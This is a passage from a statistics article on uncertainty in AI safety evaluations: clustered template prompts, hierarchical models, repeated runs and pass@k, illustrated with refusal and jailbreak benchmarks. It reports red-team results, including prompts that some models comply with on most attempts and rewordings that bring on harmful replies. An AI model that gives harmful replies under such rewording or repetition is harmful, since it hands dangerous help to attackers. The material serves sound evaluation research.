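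The method needs many clusters, not just many items. *GYROval* cites a review by Cameron and Miller (a different Miller), which found that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and says that with 11 to 20, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

With only ten templates, an interval that uses the 1.96 multiplier has only about 90% coverage, even if the template averages follow a normal curve. A standard correction multiplies the standard error by √(10/9) and replaces 1.96 with 2.26, the multiplier from Student's t distribution for ten observations. The corrected interval runs from 4% to 56%.

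The formula can also fail completely. If the model complies with exactly one prompt in every template, the differences within each template add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. The interval then runs from 20% to 20%, which is more precise than 50 prompts can justify. The cluster bootstrap, which the software package *evalci* (2026) offers, draws whole clusters with replacement instead of single items. It fails in the same way, because every resample of these templates has a rate of 20%.

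### Correlations in actual tests

Miller's ratios can be used to calculate how strongly results within a cluster agreed. The square of each ratio is the variance inflation. If every cluster in a test has m items, the correlation between results in the same cluster is the inflation minus one, divided by m − 1.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, measured the correlation directly. It has about 45 question variants for each maintenance rule. The table lists the average correlation over 30 models alongside the three values derived from Miller.

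| Test | What a cluster shares | Items | Average cluster size | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | a passage | 3,498 | 3.3 | 0.09 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | a problem, in ten languages | 2,500 | 10 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| DROP | a passage | 9,622 | 16 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | a maintenance rule | about 5,200 | 45 | 0.90 | about 130 |

The values of r differ too much to support a standard assumption. Two reading tests, both with several questions per passage, have values of 0.09 and 0.54. The question variants in *DiagnosticIQ* are probably the most similar to harmful prompts written from a template, and they are nearly redundant. At a pass rate of 75%, accounting for the clusters widens the margin from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

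None of these tests measures refusal. Kaur notes that developers build red-team test sets from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, but none of the nine public disclosures she reviewed describes how the results depend on one another. Her illustration uses clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, which inflates the variance by a factor of 3.4. If AdvBench's 520 prompts had that structure, the upper bound on the harmful-reply rate after observing none would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. With the correlation in *DiagnosticIQ* instead, it would be about 12%.

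Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, whose roughly 12,000 questions fall into 14 subjects. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001 over nine pairs, but for one pair it was about 0.036, enough to inflate the variance 31.5 times and leave the equivalent of 380 independent questions. This correction is appropriate only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of possible subjects. If the claim concerns these 14 alone, they are not a sample from a larger set, and clustering by subject makes the interval too wide.

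Repeated answers to one prompt form a cluster too, and *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.26 among them.

### Scaling the counts

A simple remedy for small tests is to divide the successes and failures by the variance inflation and put the results into one of the better interval formulas. With f for the inflation, the uniform prior gives

Beta(1 + s/f, 1 + (n − s)/f)

The analyst can estimate r by comparing the variation between templates with the variation inside them. Let k be the number of templates, and pₜ the observed rate in template t. Then

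- between templates: B = m × Σ(pₜ − p)² / (k − 1)
- within templates: W = m × Σpₜ(1 − pₜ) / [k(m − 1)]
- correlation: r = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W]

For the ten templates with 15 compliances, B is 0.678 and W is 0.110, so r is 0.51 and the inflation is about 3. Dividing both counts by 3 gives 5 compliances in 16.7 prompts. Both Wilson's formula and the uniform prior give an interval of about 14% to 54% for this scaled result.

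Kaur objects to using the exact interval this way, because its guarantee applies to a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is neither whole nor a count of trials. She would report the exact interval for the original counts, next to one from a model that includes the dependence. Scaling does remove the guarantee, but the objection is weaker for Wilson's interval and the uniform-prior interval, which never guaranteed 95% coverage at every rate. A more practical problem is that ten templates give only a rough estimate of r, and the scaled interval treats this estimate as exact.

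### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the overall rate and the correlation together, so its interval includes the uncertainty about both. In the beta-binomial version, which Bowyer and colleagues use, each template has its own rate θₜ, drawn from

Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The mean of this distribution is the overall rate θ. The parameter d controls how much the templates differ. With a large d, they all have nearly the same rate, and with a d close to zero, the model complies with almost everything in some templates and almost nothing in the others. The variance of the template rates is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1). This is also the covariance of two results from the same template, so the correlation is

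r = 1/(d + 1)

and d = 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Averaging over the unknown θₜ gives the probability of sₜ successes in a template of m prompts:

[m! / (sₜ! (m − sₜ)!)] × B(sₜ + dθ, m − sₜ + d(1 − θ)) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here B(a, b) is the area under the curve x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1) between 0 and 1.

The analyst also needs priors for θ and d. Bowyer and colleagues choose a uniform prior for θ and a Gamma(1,1) distribution for d, which has a mean of 1 and falls off exponentially. To compute the interval, they use weighted draws from the priors, as they do when two models answer the same questions. The following code does this for the ten templates:

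```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import betabinom

hits = np.array([5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0])   # out of 5 each
rng = np.random.default_rng()
theta = rng.uniform(size=(100_000, 1))
d = rng.gamma(1, 1, size=(100_000, 1))

logw = betabinom.logpmf(hits, 5, d * theta, d * (1 - theta)).sum(axis=1)
w = np.exp(logw - logw.max())
draws = rng.choice(theta[:, 0], size=100_000, p=w / w.sum())
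print(np.percentile(draws, [2.5, 97.5]))   # about 0.15 and 0.56
```

Here are the results of each method for the same 15 compliances:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, ignoring templates | 17% to 43% |
| Wilson, ignoring templates | 19% to 44% |
| Clustered standard error | 8% to 52% |
| Clustered standard error, corrected for ten clusters | 4% to 56% |
| Counts scaled to the effective sample size | 14% to 54% |
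| Hierarchical beta-binomial | 15% to 56% |

The four methods that account for templates differ mostly in their lower limits. The symmetrical intervals extend too low, for the same reason the normal approximation does on small tests of independent items. All four upper limits are above 50%, well above those from the two methods that don't account for templates.

Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models are closely related. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a hierarchical model in which every pair of items in a cluster has the same covariance implies the same variance, on average, as Miller's formula. If the two methods give clearly different answers on a large test, the correlation probably varies between clusters.

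The UK AI Security Institute has published software for more complicated structures, where items are grouped into subdomains and subdomains into domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that works with the log-odds of success and draws each domain's value from a common normal distribution. This produces partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a domain with little data towards the overall average. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues criticise Miller's approach for needing roughly 20 to 30 results per group, which is often too expensive when testing AI agents.

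One of the priors that Luettgau and colleagues call mildly informative is quite strong. In an example with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which implies a correlation within domains of less than 0.01. The model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of almost 1.8 in log-odds. With 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, the data easily outweighed the prior. On a test with ten templates of five prompts each, a prior like this could hide most of the clustering, whereas the Gamma(1,1) prior implies a great deal of it.

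*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap and with two methods that ignore clusters. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. This stability is an advantage, but the intervals around stable estimates can still be too narrow, and only a test with known true rates can measure their coverage.

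### A simulation with known true rates

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data. They drew an overall rate and a value of d, generated clustered results from them, and checked whether each method's interval contained the overall rate. Only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every test size. On small tests, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the overall rate too rarely, as did those from every method that ignored the clusters, including Wilson's interval and even the exact one.

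The failures are convincing evidence that even a careful interval for independent items gives no protection against dependence. The hierarchical model's success is less informative because the simulation drew θ and d from the same priors that the model assumes. This guarantees correct average coverage, just as it does for the uniform-prior interval with independent items.

In an appendix, they repeated the simulation with the same concentrated and fixed overall rates used for independent items. With the concentrated rates, the hierarchical model's coverage stayed close to the stated level. But they still drew d from Gamma(1,1) each time, which implies an average correlation of about 0.6 and only about a one in 8,000 chance of a correlation below 0.1. A test like RACE-H would be at the very edge of what they simulated.

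So the simulations do not show how the model performs when its assumption about the correlation is wrong. The intervals are probably wider than necessary if the true correlation is 0.1 and there are few clusters, and probably too narrow if the correlation is close to 1. The model's performance also depends on the number and size of the clusters, which the paper does not state. The fixed rates again leave out very low misuse rates.

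Bowyer and colleagues also write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data like these. That seems too pessimistic, since survey statisticians routinely scale counts to an effective sample size. A comparison with that method would have been useful.

### When every result agrees

Estimating the correlation requires some variation in the results. If the model refuses all 50 prompts, the variation between templates and within them is zero, so the formula for r becomes 0/0. The clustered standard error is also zero, and the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of zero width.

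The correlation still matters, because clustering makes a test with no failures more likely. A model with a true misuse rate of 5% would refuse all 50 independent prompts in 8% of tests. If the prompts instead come from ten templates, five from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial model raises this to 31%. If all prompts from the same template get the same result, it rises to 60%.

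If the prompts are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound under the uniform prior is 5.7%. If each template acts as one item, the evaluator has effectively seen 0 compliances in 10, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%. An evaluator who reports 5.7% in the second case is badly overconfident, because a model with a misuse rate just above 5.7% would pass the whole test 56% of the time.

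For correlations in between, the bound depends on the method. The second column below uses the effective sample size, and the third uses the beta-binomial model with the correlation fixed at the value shown.

| Correlation within a template | Upper bound, scaled counts | Upper bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.25 | 10.9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 19.9% | 17% |
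| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% |

Scaling the counts is the more cautious choice here. The lower figures from the beta-binomial model depend on the shape of the Beta distribution as well as on the correlation. If instead most templates never work, and the AI model complies with slightly more than half of the prompts in the others, a correlation of 0.5 gives a bound of about 15%, close to the figure from scaling.

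The full hierarchical model gives a single answer without requiring the evaluator to specify a correlation. With Bowyer and colleagues' priors, the upper bound after 50 refusals is about 17%, but this figure comes largely from the prior for d. The average correlation rises slightly, from 0.60 before the test to about 0.67 after it, only because clean results are more likely when prompts are redundant.

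Kaur asks developers to report the correlation estimated from the test, or an upper limit for it. After a test with no harmful replies, they can report only the upper limit. She also accepts intervals from generalized estimating equations, a regression method that usually relies on clustered standard errors. This method doesn't help after such a test either, because it can't estimate a rate above zero without at least one harmful reply.

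An evaluator could instead run the same prompts on an older or less guarded model that complies with some of them, and use the correlation from that model's results. The correlations in *DiagnosticIQ* give some reason to think this could work, because they ranged only from 0.87 to 0.91 across 30 models. Refusals may not be as consistent, since safety training might lead one model to refuse every prompt that uses a template, while another model's refusals depend on the request inside it.

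Without such a measurement, it is safest to count templates instead of prompts. This is a strict rule for a test that rewords a few originals. If a model complied with none of 50 prompts based on five templates, the upper bound would be 39%. An evaluator who can still change the test would do better to write 50 unrelated prompts, which cost no more to run and would lower the bound to 5.7% for the same result.

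## Repeated runs, and whether the claim is about these items or new ones

An evaluator who can't write more prompts can still run the existing ones again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth. Ten runs of 50 prompts give 500 results but still cover only 50 prompts, so using 500 as n in the interval formula can be a mistake.

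Whether that is right depends on the claim. A fixed-set claim is only about the items in the test. Each item has its own rate, the share of runs on which the model would comply if the evaluator kept running that item forever. The true rate is the average of these rates over the test set. Only the model's randomness makes the result uncertain, because anyone who repeated the test would use the same items.

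A new-item claim is about a larger population of items, and the test set is a sample from it. The true rate is the average over that population, so the measured rate also depends on which items were sampled.

In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers the fixed-set claim the right one for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on it. Questions about what a model can do in general usually require the new-item claim, which Miller's standard errors address. Most safety questions are of this kind, since users will send requests that aren't in the test. But a fixed-set claim is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether an update changed the model's behaviour on a standard set of prompts.

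### Splitting the variance

Suppose that a test has M items with R runs each, and that item i has rate pᵢ. A single run of that item has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Let w be the average of these variances over the items, and let b be the variance of the rates themselves. If the average rate is θ, the average of pᵢ² is θ² + b, and therefore

w = θ − (θ² + b) = θ(1 − θ) − b

So the within-item variance w and the between-item variance b add up to θ(1 − θ), the variance of a single result under the binomial model.

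For a fixed-set claim, the rates pᵢ are fixed numbers, and only w matters. Averaging over MR independent runs gives

SE for these items = √( w / (MR) )

For a new-item claim, each item's rate is also a random draw from the population, which adds b to the variance of that item's observed rate:

SE for new items = √( (b + w/R) / M )

Extra runs reduce only the w/R term, while extra items reduce both terms. The new-item formula is the earlier cluster formula, with the runs of one item as the cluster and b/(b + w) as the correlation.

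### Twenty prompts with ten runs each

Suppose that a model complies with half of 20 prompts 5% of the time and with the other half 95% of the time. The average rate is 50%. The within-item variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the between-item variance is 0.45² = 0.2025. With ten runs per prompt:

| Claim | Variance of the observed rate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
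| These 20 prompts | 0.0475/200 | 1.5 | 47% to 53% |
| 200 pooled runs, ignoring prompts | 0.25/200 | 3.5 | 43% to 57% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.2025/20 + 0.0475/200 | 10.2 | 30% to 70% |

The uniform-prior interval for 100 compliances in 200 runs is 43.1% to 56.9%, nearly the same as the pooled interval in the table. It is more than twice as wide as it should be for these 20 prompts and about a third as wide as it should be for new ones. If an evaluator repeatedly drew 20 new prompts from a population split evenly between the two kinds, the pooled interval would contain the population's 50% compliance rate in only about 49% of tests.

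An evaluator doesn't know the two variances but can estimate them from the results. Suppose that, among the ten prompts with a low rate, six produce no compliance in ten runs, three produce one and one produces two, with the reverse pattern among the other ten. This code computes both standard errors:

```python
import numpy as np

R = 10
hits = np.array([0]*6 + [1]*3 + [2] + [8] + [9]*3 + [10]*6)
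M = len(hits)
p = hits / R

w = (p * (1 - p)).mean() * R / (R - 1)
print(np.sqrt(w / (M * R)))          # 0.015 for these prompts
print(np.sqrt(p.var(ddof=1) / M))    # 0.104 for new prompts
```

A few runs understate an item's variance, and the factor R/(R − 1) corrects for this. The last line needs no separate estimate of w, because the observed rates already vary for both reasons. With 20 prompts, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 2.09, so the estimated interval for new prompts is 28% to 72%.

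The same two variances show what other designs would achieve:

| Design | SE for the prompts tested, in points | SE for new prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 1 run each | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| 20 prompts, 10 runs each | 1.5 | 10.2 |
| 20 prompts, 1,000 runs each | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| 200 prompts, 1 run each | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Running 200 prompts once each gives an estimate as precise as running 20 prompts ten times each when the claim is about the tested prompts, and about three times as precise when the claim is about new ones. An evaluator with a fixed number of runs should therefore spread them over as many different prompts as possible, unless writing a prompt costs much more than running one.

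### One run per item

Most tests run each item once. In that case, if the items are a random sample, the binomial interval is right for a claim about new items, because the variance (b + w)/M equals θ(1 − θ)/M. For a claim about this fixed set of items, the interval is too wide whenever the items have different rates, because it includes the between-item variance b.

With the 20 prompts above and one run each, the uniform-prior interval for 10 compliances is about 30% to 70%. Intervals computed this way miss the 50% average for these prompts in only about one in 13,000 tests. In Ye's extreme case, half the items always succeed and half always fail, so the count is the same every time, but the binomial formula still gives a wide interval.

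The excess width is harmless, but an evaluator with only one run per item can't remove it. If a model complies with 10 of 20 prompts, it may comply half the time on every prompt, or always comply with 10 and never with the other 10. A second run of each prompt would distinguish these cases.

The two claims differ most when a test has no failures. Suppose a model refuses each of 50 prompts in all ten runs. For these prompts, the exact 95% upper bound on the average misuse rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or 0.6%. For new prompts, the bound that holds however the rates vary is still 5.8%, the same as with one run per prompt. In the worst case, the model always complies with a few prompts in the population and never with the rest, so repeated runs add no information. They would justify a tighter bound if the evaluator had reason to think that harmful prompts usually have intermediate rates, but ten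 refusals per prompt don't provide that reason.

### Measurements on code

Ye cites a 2026 finding that a pooled interval is about twice too wide for one claim and twice too narrow for the other. It comes from Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, who ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from the LeetCode website. The site's own judge marked each program as accepted or not. Here are the widths of the 95% intervals for three of the models:

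| Model | Pass rate | Pooled, in points | These problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 8.6 | 4.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 6.9 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 8.4 | 1.9 | 18.6 |

Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the pooled interval was a median of 1.96 times too wide for these problems and 2.05 times too narrow for new ones. This is because on about 80% of problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74.

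To check coverage, Zhou and colleagues simulated tests with rates resembling those of three of the models. The pooled Wilson interval contained the average for new problems in only 60% to 72% of tests, and it contained the average for the tested problems in at least 99.6%. Their own interval for the tested problems, a normal approximation using w, contained that average in 91% to 95% of tests. Its coverage was lowest for Qwen-Turbo, whose results varied so little between runs that w was hard to estimate.

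A test can show that one model is better on its own items without showing that it would be better on new ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 69.1% of runs and Qwen-Plus 63.6%. Given the published within-item variances, this difference is about 3.5 standard errors for the 99 problems tested, so Flash-Lite is almost certainly better on them. For new problems, Zhou and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two models at the 95% level. They couldn't distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking, though a rough calculation suggests that about half of those 12 pairs differ on the tested problems.

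They also calculated how much repeated runs could narrow the interval for a claim about new problems. Compared with a single run per problem, even infinitely many runs would reduce the variance by a factor of only 1 + w/b. The median factor was 1.34, which narrows the interval by 14%. For the model whose results varied most between runs, the interval would narrow by at most 23%.

If each new item costs c_item and each run costs c_run, the most precise new-item estimate for a given budget uses

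R = √( (w/b) × (c_item / c_run) )

runs per item. For the 20 prompts above, this gives about five runs if writing a prompt costs as much as 100 runs, and one run if it costs as much as four. Zhou and colleagues think the better reason to repeat is to learn the size of w and b, for which they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item.

These figures apply to one set of problems and one temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The temperature was low, at 0.3, and a higher one would probably increase the within-item variance. The problems were simply the most recent ones, so treating them as a random sample from some population is an idealisation, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

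### Resampling runs

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole items with all their runs, gives an interval for new items. Zhou and colleagues used a two-level version that also resamples the runs within each chosen item. Its coverage was 95% to 96% in their simulations. But in a simulation by the job-search company Indeed, with 200 inputs and five runs each, coverage was about 99% for the two-level version and 95% for the ordinary one.

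Both findings make sense. The observed rates already include the randomness of the runs, so resampling the runs counts it twice. The double counting matters little when runs of the same item nearly always agree, as they did on the programming problems. But in the company's simulation, the correlation between runs of the same item was only 0.025, so almost all the variance was within items. The ordinary cluster bootstrap is the safer of the two, as long as there are many items and their results vary.

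Another mistake is to replace each item's runs with their majority result. If a model is right 70% of the time on every item, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. An interval built from the majorities describes the accuracy of majority voting instead of the accuracy of a single run. In the same simulation, such intervals contained the single-run accuracy in 6.7% of tests with three runs per item and in none of the tests with five.

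### A posterior for each prompt

A fixed-set claim also allows questions about individual items. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt its own Beta posterior, computed from its runs just as for a whole test. They get a posterior for the test set by drawing a rate from each prompt's posterior and computing a summary, such as the average rate, the worst prompt's rate or the number of prompts with rates above some threshold.

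They applied this to 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a refusal test. They used the Jeffreys prior because they expected a model to refuse a given prompt nearly always or nearly never. GPT-4o mini refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time, but with 90% probability there was at least one prompt that it refused less than 2% of the time. An average refusal rate would not reveal such a prompt, and anyone who found it would get a harmful reply on almost every attempt.

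The method gave a more encouraging result for an agent doing 15 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The agent failed four tasks in a single run, but completed two of them in at least 10 of 15 further runs. Even for the hardest task, there was a 90% probability that its success rate was at least 3%.

Kher and colleagues say that single runs overstate reliability. In one run, an agent passed 17 of 27 questions from GAIA, a test of web research, but the posterior estimates of its pass rate were above 90% for only six questions. This comparison is a little unfair, because passing a question once doesn't imply a 90% pass rate. The averages are a better comparison, at 63% for the single run and 54% for the posterior. However, the single run always took the model's most likely next word, while the repeated runs used a temperature of 1, so some of the gap may come from that difference.

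The worst-prompt summary also depends heavily on the prior when there are few runs. If a model refused each of 20 prompts in all ten runs, putting a separate uniform prior on each prompt's refusal rate would give an estimate of around 74% for the worst prompt.

One practical advantage is that the evaluator can decide after each run which prompt to try next. Kher and colleagues chose the prompt expected to most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed the threshold. On the two agent tests, this needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than giving every prompt the same number of runs. On JailbreakBench with a threshold of 95%, it saved no runs, because nearly every prompt needed many runs to show that it was above the threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved at least 54% of the runs.

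All these posteriors describe a fixed set of prompts. Kher and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave generalising to new prompts to future work.

The intervals of Hariri and colleagues support the same claim, though their paper presents them as measures of a model's performance in general. For pass-or-fail results with a uniform prior on each item, their formula for the variance of the average is

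(1/M²) × Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (R + 3)

where mᵢ is the add-one estimate for item i. The sum includes each item's own uncertainty but no term for differences between items. For the 20 prompts with the counts in the code above, the standard error is 2.0 points, a little more than the correct 1.5 for these prompts and far less than the 10.2 for new ones.

With enough runs, the interval for a fixed set of questions shrinks toward zero width, even if the set is small. Hariri and colleagues used up to 80 runs per question. On a 30-question test with the same mixture of 5% and 95% rates, 80 runs per question would give a standard error of 0.4 points for those questions and 8.2 points for new ones. Under their rule, one model is better than another if the two intervals don't overlap, but that result applies only to the questions tested.

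### Refusal tests with repeated runs

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, with five runs per prompt. It also tested them on a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-calibrated model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Seven models refused in all 75 runs of that set, and the paper gives each model a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100%.

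For these 15 prompts, this interval is reasonable and probably conservative. It would be right for new prompts only if runs of the same prompt were independent. If all five runs of a prompt always agree, the data amount to 15 refusals in 15, and the Wilson interval has a lower bound of 79.6%, well below the 95% standard. Four of the seven models were Anthropic's, and their refusals on this set all came from a content filter outside the model, which may well give the same result on every run of a prompt.

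On the main test, the runs of at least some models agreed very closely. When Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, the newer model refused 23 prompts that the older one had mostly answered. Each prompt was run five times, and 112 runs changed from an answer to a refusal, close to the 115 that would have changed if all five runs of each prompt had agreed. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of runs on the 47 harmless prompts. Pooling the runs gives an interval of 70.8% to 81.6%, but counting prompts instead gives about 63% to 86%.

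Using a separate uniform prior for each prompt would cause a different problem. For 75 refusals in 75 runs, Hariri and colleagues' formula gives an average refusal rate of 86%, with an interval of about 79% to 92%. The interval excludes the observed 100% because the 15 priors together add 15 imaginary lapses to the 75 refusals. This is the same averaging problem described earlier for categories.

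Even a claim about a fixed set of items holds only for the settings used. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 of their prompts with four other system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. For the three models not made by Anthropic, refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points depending on the system prompt.

The share of runs with a lapse can be small even when many prompts produce at least one. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started from prompts that two OpenAI models had refused and tried 25 rewordings of each. The same arithmetic applies to these rewordings as to repeated runs of identical text.

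| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a lapse | 71 of 1,625 (4.4%) | 87 of 1,649 (5.3%) |
| Original prompts with at least one lapse | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 21 of 66 (31.8%) |
| Prompts expected to show a lapse if all had the same rate | 67% | 74% |

Heverin rightly takes the second row as evidence that a single refusal overstates safety, since all of these prompts had passed a single test. But the last row shows that the lapses were concentrated in fewer prompts than would be expected by chance. Affected prompts had an average of about four lapses in 25 runs, and most prompts had none.

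This concentration makes a pooled interval too narrow for claims about new prompts. For GPT-4o, the pooled standard error is 0.51 points, but the clustered standard error would be 0.88 points even if the 71 lapses were spread as evenly as possible over the 18 affected prompts. To estimate the share of prompts with at least one lapse, an evaluator can use 18 of 65 directly, which gives a Wilson interval of 18% to 40%. That share is based on 25 rewordings of each prompt and would probably rise with more.

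### The chance of at least one success

Evaluations of models on code and mathematics often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The same measure gives the chance that a person who sends a harmful prompt k times gets at least one harmful reply. For an item with rate p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The average pass rate doesn't determine the average pass@k. In the example of 20 prompts with rates of 5% and 95%, pass@10 is 40% for the prompts at 5% and almost 100% for those at 95%, so the average is 70%. If all 20 prompts had a rate of 50%, the average would be 99.9%. An interval for the pooled rate therefore can't be converted into one for pass@k.

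When k is much larger than the number of runs, the data give a useful lower bound but no useful upper bound. A prompt with no compliance in ten runs may have a compliance rate of zero, or a rate of 1%, which would almost certainly produce compliance at least once in 1,000 runs.

Ye's method gives intervals for pass@k and other features of a fixed test set, such as the share of items solved at least half the time. It starts from the observed shares of items with at least one success, at least two, and so on. For each possible distribution of item success rates, it calculates the expected shares and how much they would vary across repeated runs of the same items. It keeps every distribution whose expected shares are within a margin of the observed ones. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of pass@k, or another chosen feature, among those distributions. As in Wilson's interval,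 the margin depends on the candidate being tested rather than the observed results.

Ye's interval has at least the stated coverage for any number of items and runs and any set of rates, but it can be wider than the interval from a competing method without that guarantee. In Ye's simulations, it was wider with 32 runs per item and about the same width with 128. On real data, it was wider at every size up to 128 runs. The usual bootstrap, which treats each item's observed rate as its true rate, had too little coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings. For a plain average over 20 prompts, the fixed-set standard error above is much simpler.

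Another approach uses the other items to inform the estimate for each one. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, fit a distribution to all the items' rates and use it to predict pass@k for values of k larger than the number of runs they have. They found that giving a rate of exactly zero its own probability was particularly helpful when many items had rates near zero. The prediction then depends on the shape of the fitted distribution close to zero, where a few runs per item provide little information.

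Extending pass@k to new items is even harder. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested 95% intervals for pass@16 on groups of similar problems, after widening them for the correlation within groups. The intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time with 20 groups of five, and 76% with ten groups of ten. The widening used the usual correction for clusters, which was designed for average rates and was not enough here.

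### Ten attempts on one network

Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts came from repeated runs of a single item, a simulated network. The uniform-prior interval of 10.9% to 61.0% is a fixed-set interval for that network. If nothing carried over between attempts, the ten runs share one value of pᵢ, so there is no pooling error.

The result gives no information about how success rates vary between networks. With M = 1, the code above would divide by zero when estimating the standard error for new items. A hierarchical model would produce an interval, but its width would come from the analyst's prior on how much networks differ.

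A second network barely helps. The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts on the first network and 3 of 10 on the second, an average of 45% with a standard error of 15 points. With only two networks, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 12.7, so the interval is 45% plus or minus 191 points. With ten networks and the same spread between them, the margin would be about 15 points, even with only ten attempts on each.

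## Items picked on purpose, changed use and grading errors

The 15-point margin for ten networks would be right only if the ten were a random sample of all the networks that matter. The AI Security Institute built its network as a test instead of drawing it from a list, and most evaluators choose their prompts in much the same way.

### Test sets that are not samples

Coverage depends on what would change if someone repeated the test. If the claim is only about the prompts in the test set, random variation in the model's responses is enough. A claim about users' requests also needs a sampling process that could have drawn other prompts from those requests, and most test sets have no such process. A sceptic can therefore argue that no interval formula gives these test sets 95% coverage of the rate on users' requests.

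In Kaur's worst case, all harmful replies come from one kind of request, which is very rare in the test and very common in use. The test will usually produce no harmful replies even though most real requests lead to harm. Without an assumption linking the test to use, such a result puts no upper bound on the rate of harmful replies in use. For example, if a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies with 40% of the same requests in another language, testing it on a million English prompts would not reveal the problem.

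Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the low score doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow that comparison.

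Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) published an early study of the problem, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They point out that a benchmark average treats the prompts as a random sample of real use, although the mix of prompts that matters varies from one use to another. They found that models' results were correlated across prompts, partly because some prompts were similar in meaning and partly because language models have common failure points. Accounting for these correlations could change the ranking of models on major benchmarks.

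The assumed mix of tasks can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model solves 90% of coding tasks and 60% of writing tasks, while another solves 75% and 80%. The second model is better on an even mix, but the first is better for anyone whose tasks are more than 57% coding.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes stating such assumptions and testing them. Checking whether test conversations resemble real ones takes far less data than a benchmark does. Testing the separate assumption that good scores lead to good outcomes requires data on outcomes, not just a better benchmark.

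### Items chosen because they are hard

Evaluators often keep items that earlier models failed. This makes the measured rate too high, and it can also hide changes between models.

Suppose an older model complies 1% of the time on 900 prompts and 50% of the time on another 100, for an average of 5.9%. The evaluator runs each prompt once and keeps those that produced compliance, about 9 from the large group and 50 from the small one. The older model's compliance rate on these selected prompts is about 43%. A new model complies 6% of the time on the 900 prompts and 10% on the 100, for a slightly higher average of 6.4%. Its rate on the selected prompts is only about 9%, so it looks far safer than the older model even though it complies slightly more often across all 1,000 prompts.

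Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that prompts chosen this way predicted changes in real use poorly. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Results on prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for a random sample of ordinary traffic. Both figures are rough because the comparison covers only a few kinds of disallowed content in a few releases.

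### Failures found by searching

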